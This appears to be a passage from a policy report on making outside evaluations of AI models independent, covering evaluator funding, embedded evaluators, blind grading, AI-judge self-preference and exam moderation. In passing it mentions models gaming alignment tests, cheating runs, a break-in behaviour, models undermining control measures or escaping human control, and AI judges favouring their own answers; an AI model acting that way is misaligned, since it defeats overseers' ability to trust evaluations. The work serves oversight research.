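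Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests the bonus helped. An AI developer that copied only one part could not assume it would get most of the benefit. Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model, because a second agency can measure emissions from the same chimney, while many AI risks have no agreed measure.

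The 20% rate suits auditors who write many reports. If an auditor files ten false readings, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets a back-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an AI evaluator that published three false reports a year, the chance would be only 49%, so someone would need to repeat a much larger share of its work.

### Six questions about an outside evaluator

The Gujarat reform changed who selected, paid and checked the auditors, and who could end their work. AI evaluation also raises questions about access and publication, because a developer can often refuse evaluators access or hold back their reports. Gujarat's auditors could visit the factory and sent their reports to the regulator themselves.

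| Question | Terms that invite leniency | Terms that discourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | Someone else, ideally by a random draw from a qualified list |
| Who pays? | The developer, which can offer more work or stop | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Who can end the work? | The developer, without telling anyone | Not the developer, or only with a public notice |
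| What access does the evaluator get? | A finished model, shortly before release | Whatever the developer's own testers can see |
| Who approves publication? | The developer | The evaluator, after removing a few agreed kinds of secret |
| Who checks the evaluator? | Nobody | Another evaluator with the same access |

Someone who commissions an evaluation can write most of the items in the right-hand column into the contract. The exceptions are the random draw and the central pool, which need several developers or a government to cooperate.

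### Reports that a developer can hold back

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That right may have covered METR's verdict that Sol fell short of "Critical", which relied partly on scores OpenAI had supplied. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

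METR's account is credible, partly because METR volunteered a fact that weakens its own report. But a developer's right of approval can affect what gets published even if the developer never edits a report. An evaluator that expects objections can soften a draft before sending it, and readers never see a report that a developer has blocked.

METR had already tried a freer arrangement in its pilot study of four AI companies in early 2026. None of the four could veto the public report. However, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its confidential information. If one had withdrawn after reading a harsh draft, the public report would have covered the other three without mentioning it.

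METR also acknowledges less formal pressure. It depends on good relationships with developers, and this affected how hard it resisted their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is easy to defend, but they all gave companies the benefit of the doubt, even though none of the companies was paying METR.

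In its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than not being told. They still can't tell whether METR interpreted that evidence well, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

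A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about those redactions in November 2026. Anthropic replied that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. In the letter, the head of the company's UK and Irish business accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators have often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot examine by questioning a model. Apollo was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself,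 so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

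The publication terms are better than those for Sol. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, though the terms are new and a serious disagreement would better show whether they work.

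Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank examiner works for a public body and the bank cannot remove them.

Working inside a company can also make an evaluator more sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists and economists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's three-year limit was one remedy, and AI developers could also rotate their evaluators. But rotation would be very burdensome, because each new team would have to learn how the company trains and monitors its models.

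OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September 2026. Two months later OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under those terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

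Each organisation has a limited task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they detect deception. This review is especially relevant to readers of system cards because it examines a developer's own tests instead of adding new ones.

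NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to a White House agreement and did not mention the stronger pledge.

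A narrow task limits which problems an evaluator can find. An evaluator with six weeks and an agreed subject can report everything it sees accurately and still miss the company's worst problem. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not examine. Any outside evaluator could ask for the same right, and granting it would do an honest developer little harm.

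### Who selects and pays AI evaluators now

METR has largely solved the problem of payment. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce EU rules on AI. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it does accept large amounts of free use of developers' models, which it needs for its tests.

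METR has not solved the problem of developers choosing their evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, and 12 of them came from partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. The list therefore includes no closed model (one available only through its developer) that METR evaluated without the developer's involvement.

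Other evaluators have closer financial ties to developers. Anthropic lists financial independence among its criteria for evaluators and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it gains when they trust AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what access evaluators should have.

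Government institutes do better on selection and payment. Ministers decide who runs the UK AI Security Institute, and taxpayers fund it, so it does not need a developer's business. But it tests models by agreement with their developers, who can limit what it sees. It also had no power to delay GPT-5.5 when it could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country. In its letter to the Commons committee, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report and also said how much it values its partnership with the UK government.

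### What laws and pledges require

More outside evaluations are coming, but the main rules behind them leave Gujarat's central problem largely untouched.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

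The Illinois law SB 315 will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law is binding, a developer will not be able to avoid an audit by withdrawing from a pilot. But requiring an independent audit does not settle who picks the auditor or who pays. Gujarat's factories were also required to have independent audits, and false reports were still common.

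The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks for outside evaluations of models that could cause large-scale harm. The developer appoints the evaluators, and can go without them if a similar model is already known to be safe enough or if it searches and finds nobody qualified.

None of these three appears to create a random draw or a central pool, so developers will probably choose and pay their own auditors. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to help. In those cases, a public authority selects the evaluator and the developer cannot simply decline.

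### A central pool for AI, and the objections

In a system modelled on Gujarat's, developers would pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to their sales. A public body would keep a list of evaluators qualified to test for each kind of danger, draw one for each new model and pay it a fixed fee. The developer could object only for a stated reason, such as the evaluator also working for a competitor. Another evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests on a stored copy of the same model.

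The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, auditors earned more if their reports matched a physical measurement. Two AI evaluators who earn more by agreeing might each report whatever they expect the other to say. A bonus should therefore apply only to tests with a fixed scoring rule and not to judgements about whether a model is safe.

As of their 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues knew of no country or industry where a law had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. AI developers and evaluators have several reasons to doubt that such a law would work for them.

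#### Too few experts

Very few people can test the most advanced models well, so a random draw might pick an evaluator who can't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An unskilled evaluator could also make a dangerous model look safe by failing to draw out its capabilities.

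The shortage of experts is partly due to a lack of money. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that fundraising limits its recruitment because AI companies pay so much. Yet the amounts evaluators need are small by the industry's standards. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, enough to fund 40 such programmes. With that much money, evaluators could compete for existing experts, though training new ones would take time.

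Choosing an evaluator at random from a list can help even when the list is short. Suppose only three organisations can test for a certain danger, and one is lenient. A developer that knows which one is lenient can choose it every time, whereas a random draw would pick it a third of the time.

#### Secrets that might leak

Developers worry that outsiders will leak valuable or dangerous information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

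A longer list of evaluators would give attackers more targets, and at least one evaluator has already been attacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

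Embedding evaluators reduces this risk because they can work on the developer's own machines. It could also let a second evaluator read METR's unredacted report inside Anthropic's offices and announce whether it agreed with METR's interpretation, without publishing any of the evidence. The Commons committee would still not see the secrets, but it would no longer have to rely on one organisation's account of what they mean. Secrecy is a good reason to limit what evaluators publish, but not to let the developer choose them.

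#### Shared staff and funders

AI safety is a small field, and people move between developers, evaluators and government institutes. Barnes has admitted that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was willing to accept donations from some employees of AI companies, but it has since dropped that policy. The UK AI Security Institute both evaluates models and helps to fund METR, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

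These ties could also make evaluators too harsh. An organisation that raises money by warning about dangerous AI may benefit from alarming results. METR's record is some evidence against this, since METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, while criticising the company's reasoning. Disclosure and cool-off periods would help with individual conflicts. Evaluators with different backgrounds, including commercial firms and universities, would help more with beliefs that a whole field shares, though some would bring conflicts of their own.

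#### Needing to be invited back

An evaluator that will want access to a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. METR's account of its four-company study shows that this incentive affects even an organisation that takes no fees.

An evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. METR published a critical review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is encouraging, but METR had accepted Anthropic's main conclusion. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if an evaluator said that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell. With a legal right of access, evaluators would not have to depend on the developer's reaction. Until one exists, contracts could run for a fixed term and require the developer to announce if it ends one early.

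#### The burden of proof

Evaluations can wrongly put the burden of proof on those who think a model is dangerous. If a developer may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, every weakness in the testing favours release, because a short visit, a narrow task or a missing document makes danger harder to demonstrate. Better evaluators would reduce this problem but not remove it.

One approach is to have outside evaluators assess the developer's case for safety instead of looking for danger themselves, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Missing evidence then counts against the developer because it leaves a gap in the developer's argument. But this shifts the burden of proof only if someone can act when the argument fails, and at present the developer usually decides what happens next.

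Auditors may also have too little science to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

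Cotra's objection is strongest for that kind of risk, where even a perfectly independent auditor might have little more than an opinion to offer. Publishing the evidence so that other researchers can challenge the reasoning would then be more useful than an auditor's private approval. The objection is much weaker for tests with checkable answers, such as whether a model can break into a particular piece of software, because an independent evaluator can already repeat those tests if the developer provides the model.

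## Blind grading

Blinding is meant for graders who have a reason to be lenient, and it hides the information they would need to act on that reason. Outside evaluators with secure funding and a right of access have little reason to be lenient. A developer can blind its own staff without a new law or a central pool, so blinding is one of the easier ways to improve a first-party evaluation.

### What to hide, and from whom

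At least three people could favour a model during a safety evaluation, though in a small team one person may do all three jobs.

| Person | What they could do if they knew which model was up for release | What to hide from them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test | Stop early, or help a stuck model less often | Which version is the release candidate |
| Scores the answers | Give unclear answers the verdict that favours release | Who made the model, and which version wrote each answer |
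| Analyses the scores | Pick the rule for odd runs after seeing which one helps | Which code name belongs to which model |

The analyst can have the largest effect, since the rule for counting cheating runs alone changed METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol about 24-fold. An analyst who sees results for models labeled only A to F cannot easily choose the rule that favors their employer.

The desired result is harder to hide, because everyone at an AI company knows that the company wants its model to refuse harmful requests and to fail at designing viruses. But a scorer who does not know which model wrote an answer cannot tell which verdict would please the company. Narrow questions also help, because "Did the program open the locked file?" leaves less room for leniency than "Is this a serious attack?"

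Some judgements cannot be made blind. An examiner can mark an exam script that carries a number instead of a name, but UK teachers in 2020 could not predict a student's grade without knowing who the student was. In 2021 teachers graded actual work, so schools could have exchanged unnamed scripts. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limitation as the 2020 grades, because it asked people for their impressions of a model they knew.

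### Two assessors, the same patients

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding the scorer, most directly by having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in a trial. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collects results from 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required some interpretation, such as whether a wound had healed.

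For each assessor, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure with the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group. They then divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

For example, suppose a blinded and an unblinded assessor agree that treatment fails in half of the comparison group. If the blinded assessor finds that the new treatment fails in 33% of patients, an unblinded assessor with the average bias would report 24%.

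Small changes in scoring produced this bias. In the typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates. In one trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, changing the verdict on two of 140 patients would have been enough. Agreement with outsiders on most answers is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's scorers are not lenient. It matters more whether the disagreements mostly favour release.

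The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the comparison group and 35% fewer among patients who received the new treatment. They were optimistic about both groups, but only their extra optimism about the second group made the treatment look better.

The same team found a similar bias in trials that used rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) covers 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 68%, though this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 14% to 230%).

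### Why a larger analysis found little effect

A later, larger analysis by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found that blinding had little effect on average. It compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments of the same patients.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of both designs. In the table, a ratio below 1 again means that unblinded assessors made treatments look better.

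| What the studies compared | Trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two assessors within each trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Different trials, adjusted for other differences between them | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

The adjusted comparison suggests that some of the apparent effect of blinding comes from other differences between trials. For example, blinded trials may have better methods in general. But the adjusted result comes from a single study, and Pitre and colleagues rate its certainty as very low, compared with moderate for the comparison within trials. The two confidence intervals also overlap between 0.88 and 0.92, so an average exaggeration of about 10% would fit both.

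The average of 0.64 could overstate the bias in medicine as a whole. Researchers may be more likely to pay for a second assessor when they already suspect bias, and 15 of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure. Some comparisons of different trials could understate the bias because they include outcomes that leave no room for leniency, such as death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 when studies mixed such outcomes with subjective ones.

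All these averages also combine neutral assessors with assessors who hoped for a particular result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect considerably more bias in the second group, whose position is closer to that of a developer's staff. They advise against using their average as a correction factor, because the ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

Blinding only the scorer may not be enough. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that trials reported the same amount of harm from drugs whether or not the assessors were blinded (a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials), but relatively less harm when the patients, or the staff treating them, knew who was taking the drug. The person who runs a safety evaluation is the equivalent of the treating staff, and a scorer cannot correct for a test that someone ran half-heartedly.

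### An AI judge can favour its own model without seeing a name

Developers use AI judges because people are too slow and expensive to score thousands of answers. An AI judge has no financial stake in the scores, but it may show self-preference, which means scoring its own answers more generously than other judges do. Deleting the model's name may not prevent this, because other clues can reveal who wrote an answer.

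In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research service. Three AI judges scored all 1,602 results out of 10. The researchers replaced folder names with codes, removed the names of models and their makers, and withheld the cost per token, which could have identified the maker. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models.

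At first sight, Sol was slightly hard on itself. It gave its own work an average of 7.90, while the other two judges gave that work 8.11. But Sol was a strict judge of everyone. Brueckner and colleagues therefore used this adjustment:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the other models) − (the same gap according to the other judges)

The table applies it to Sol. The averages for the other eight models are calculated from the published scores.

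| Who scored | Sol's work | Other eight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 7.90 | 5.05 | 2.85 |
| The other two judges | 8.11 | 6.09 | 2.02 |

The first subtraction removes the judge's general strictness or generosity, which affects both of its scores. The second removes the model's real quality, since a good model will score higher with any judge. This leaves 2.85 − 2.02 = 0.83 points of self-preference, compared with 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

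Sol's self-preference was large enough to affect the ranking. Sol finished first overall, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but both other judges put Opus 5 first. They gave it 8.15 and 8.29, while Sol gave it 6.40.

The adjustment assumes that a strict judge is equally strict with good and bad work. If Sol deducts fewer points from good work, and its own work is good, it will seem to favour itself. Such leniency does not explain why Sol marked down Opus 5, another strong model, by 1.8 points. Sol may have found real faults that the other judges missed, but no human scored the work, so the study cannot show whether it did.

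*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all eleven of the openly available models it tested. The models answered questions about pictures, then marked their own and each other's answers against a correct answer. After adjusting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, the researchers found that models favoured themselves by 2.6 points on average. The smallest model did so by 12.9 points, and without it the average would be about 1.6. A majority vote of all eleven agreed with human markers on 96.0% of a sample of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

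### Names, style and ordinary mistakes

Judges can favour their own answers whether or not the models' names are shown. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. With the names hidden, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges placed those answers. Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places. Showing the names on a sample of the questions reduced the average self-preference by only about 0.1 places.

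Counting how often a judge ranked its own answers above others would have been a misleading measure of bias. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, largely because they were good, and the other judges also ranked Opus 5 first overall. The weakest model ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, but that was still 0.32 places higher than the other judges ranked them.

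When judges favour their own text without being told who wrote it, style is a likely cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections made by models instead of text the models had written. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Names and labels are therefore still worth hiding.

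*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers even when they scored against written criteria, and that this bias was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference. Four judges estimated whether the steps that eight models took in simulated crimes would succeed. After a similar adjustment, the one judge that scored its own model rated it 0.8 percentage points lower than expected. But when judges scored other companies' models, the differences from the expected scores ranged from −6.5 to +5.1 points. With only one judge scoring itself, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as 2.6 points.

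*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a more serious objection. A judge that cannot solve a problem is also likely to grade answers to it badly, so it may prefer its own wrong answer for the same reason it would prefer another model's wrong answer. The study controlled for this with matched answers from other models. In repeats of four well-known experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

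This could explain why the smallest model in Teja and colleagues' study seemed to favour itself so much. It seems less likely to explain the results for Sol, one of the strongest models in K-Bench. Self-preference is probably real but smaller than it appears in the raw figures, and it varies greatly between judges.

Self-preference doesn't always help the developer. It favours release when a judge is grading its own model's answers for honesty or harmlessness, but if the judge overrates that model's plan for a cyberattack, the model looks more dangerous.

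### A procedure for a safety evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model gives real help with harmful requests, and has 300 of the model's answers to score. It could blind the scoring in five steps.

| Step | What the team does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the rules | Writes down what counts as harmful help, how to treat refusals and odd runs, and which result would block release | A few days of senior staff time, and less freedom later |
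| 2. Strip identifiers | Replaces names with codes and removes costs, timings and file names | Little for short answers, more for long records of a model's work |
| 3. Mix in other models | Adds 300 answers to the same requests from other makers' models | Running those models, and twice as much scoring |
| 4. Plant known cases | Adds 60 answers on which experts already agree, half of them harmful | Expert time to write and check them |
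| 5. Reveal identities last | Finishes the scoring and analysis before anyone links codes to models | A short delay, and someone outside the team to keep the list |

The scorers now have 660 answers instead of 300, which at ten minutes each means 110 hours of expert work instead of 50. AI judges are much cheaper. Brueckner and colleagues paid $996.99 for 4,806 assessments, or about 21 cents each, so three AI judges could score all 660 answers for roughly $410. Short answers would probably cost less, because the K-Bench judges also had to open and inspect files.

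Stripping identifiers is the step most likely to fail, because staff who use a model every day may recognise its style. A model's refusals can be especially distinctive, so the team could replace every plain refusal with the same sentence. Having another model rewrite all the answers would hide more of the style, but it might remove the details that make an answer dangerous.

The team can test the blinding by asking scorers to guess which answers came from the developer's model. If they guess much better than chance, the team should report it. Medical researchers often leave out details about blinding. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that in 5 of 18 trials relying on assessors' ratings, the researchers did not explain how they kept the assessors blinded.

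The planted cases measure how often harmful answers get past the scorers. If a scorer misses one harmful answer in ten, 30 planted harmful answers will expose at least one mistake about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But 30 cases give only a rough estimate of the error rate. A scorer who misses three could have a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

With answers from other makers' models, the team can check for favouritism. If outside scorers mark the same answers, the team can apply the K-Bench adjustment to its own staff by comparing the developer's model's lead over the other models in staff scores with its lead in outsiders' scores. General strictness cancels out, as it does for an AI judge.

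A developer using AI judges should exclude all of its own models, not just the one under test. In K-Bench, Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same developer, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues recommend either excluding judges that are also being graded or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. A developer that doesn't want to send dangerous material to a competitor can run an openly available model on its own computers.

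Fixed rules will not cover everything. If a model cheats in a way nobody expected, the team should decide how to count those runs while the models still have code names, and record the reason. Blind grading also needs an exception for emergencies, so that a scorer who finds a working plan for a weapon can warn someone before the analysis is finished.

Blinding does not affect which tests the developer chooses or whether it publishes the results, and sponsored drug trials still tended to favour the sponsor's drug even when they were well blinded. Blinding only partly helps with elicitation. A person who does not know which model is the release candidate cannot try less hard with that one, but the developer can still set a time limit that is too short for every model. A developer could also see which model got which score, dislike the result and have the answers scored again. The written rules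 should therefore state that the first complete scoring counts and that the developer will report any later scoring alongside it.

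## Moderation: re-marking samples and adjusting grades

Readers of a blind-graded score still have to trust that the developer followed its own procedure. Moderation offers a check, in which an outside body re-marks a sample of a grader's work, or compares the results with a common standard, and then adjusts the grades. UK exam boards do this for coursework, which teachers mark themselves, and an outsider could do much the same with an AI developer's test results.

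### How exam boards moderate coursework

Pearson's *Coursework Moderation of Internal Components and Mark Adjustments* (2022) describes how one large exam board moderates coursework. A school marks all its students' coursework and sends the board a sample of 10 pieces if it has between 11 and 99 students, or up to 20 if it has more. The sample is random but should include the highest and lowest marks. A moderator first re-marks six pieces. If all six marks are within the tolerance, a fixed number of marks that allows for honest disagreement, the school's marks stand. If not, the moderator re-marks the rest of the sample, and the board may adjust the marks of every student in the group. Another board, OxfordAQA (2025), follows the same sequence.

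In Pearson's example, a school has 20 students and the tolerance is two marks either way. The moderator's marks for the ten sampled pieces are 2.1 lower on average, and four of them fall outside the tolerance. The board then fits a straight line through the ten pairs of marks. An ordinary line of best fit gives roughly:

adjusted mark = 0.85 × school's mark − 0.1

| School's mark | Moderator's mark | Adjusted mark |
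|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 17 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The student with 10 marks drops to 8, although the moderator agreed with the 10. The board does this, even though it looks unfair, because it is using the sample to estimate the school's general standard and has to treat the ten students whose work nobody re-marked the same as the others. The adjustment keeps the school's rank order. If the moderator thinks the order is wrong, the board asks to see more of the students' work, and in extreme cases it replaces the school's marks with the moderator's.

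The tolerance leaves some room for leniency. Pearson also gives an example of six pieces in which the moderator's marks differ from the school's by −2, −2, −2, 0, −1 and 0. The school's marks stand, even though every difference is in the students' favour. A school that knew the tolerance could add a mark or two to everyone's work without having its marks changed. A moderator of AI tests should therefore limit the average difference as well as the difference in each case.

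### England's 2020 model, step by step

Ofqual likened its 2020 model for adjusting teachers' grades to coursework moderation. The comparison is weak because nobody re-marked any work; the model predicted what each school's results would have been.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the ranking more. In earlier research, about a third of teachers' estimated grades were too high and a sixth too low, but the estimates put students in roughly the right order. For large groups, the model used the ranking but not the grades.

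Ofqual illustrates the calculation with a school that has 35 students in one A-level subject. For grade B, it works like this:

1. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students in the subject got a B or above.
2. Judging by their GCSE results and the national pattern, 38.3% of those past students should have done so.
3. By the same method, 43.7% of this year's students should get a B or above, so this year's group is stronger by 5.4 percentage points.
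4. Some students have no GCSE record on file, so the model counts only 89% of that difference, or 4.8 points. The prediction is 42.7 + 4.8 = 47.5%.
5. That is 16.6 students out of 35, so the 17 students at the top of the teachers' ranking get a B or above.
6. Ofqual then sets national grade boundaries for the subject, which can move a few borderline students up or down.

Unless the last step moved the boundary, the student ranked 18th got a C. This would have happened even if all 35 students had deserved a B and their teachers had given them one.

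Past results are a poor guide to how a class of five will do, so students in very small groups kept their teachers' grades, and those in slightly larger groups got a blend of their teachers' grades and grades based on past results. Teachers' grades were generally generous, so results in subjects with many small classes were much higher than the national prediction.

| A-level subject | Schools with very small groups | Students at A or above, compared with prediction |
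|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | +19.7 points |
| Music | 68.9% | +17.5 |
| German | 69.7% | +15.8 |
| History | 11.3% | +1.3 |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | +0.4 |

Most of the marking down therefore fell on students in large classes. Teachers had put 37.7% of all A-level entries at grade A or above, and the adjusted figure was about 27.6%, so roughly one entry in ten lost an A or A*. Some of these students had generous teachers, while others were strong students at schools with weak records. If a school had produced no A* in a subject for three years and its intake had not changed, the model predicted none in 2020 either, however good its best student was.

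Ofqual considered giving credit to improving schools but decided against it because only 0.8% of schools and colleges had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends was therefore reasonable for nearly every school, but it penalised students at the few that were genuinely improving.

### Why the adjusted grades lasted four days

Students in England received their adjusted A-level grades on 13 August 2020. On 17 August the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, except where the adjusted grade was higher.

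The model had worked by its own measures. It had kept national results close to those of 2019, and 96.4% of the adjusted grades were within one grade of the teacher's, although a student can lose a university place over a difference of one grade.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed what went wrong. All four UK nations used statistical models, which differed in their details, and all four had to abandon the results, so the quirks of England's formula cannot be the whole explanation. According to the review, the regulators checked results mostly in bulk and left individual cases to appeals, so the press soon found students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The regulators had not published the full method in advance, partly because they feared it would affect the grades that schools submitted.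 The review also identifies the widespread belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer students as a key cause of the anger, although the regulators' own analyses found that the gaps between groups had not widened. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* puts more of the blame on the results themselves, which it says contained "significant inconsistencies".

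The grades were probably harder to defend because no work had been re-marked. Nobody could show a student an essay or a test paper that deserved the lower grade. Coursework moderation also changes the marks of students whose work no moderator has seen, but it does so because a moderator read their classmates' work and found the school's marking too generous.

### The 2021 checks: plausible grades, rising results

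In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". That summer the exam boards checked teachers' grades without using a model to adjust them.

According to Ofqual's *Summer 2021 results analysis and quality assurance* (2021), the exam boards reviewed every school's plan for setting grades. They then chose particular students and subjects, and gave each school 48 hours to send in the work. Subject experts examined work from 1,101 schools and colleges, about one in five. The boards picked some schools and colleges because their grades looked unusual or because of concerns about malpractice, and others at random.

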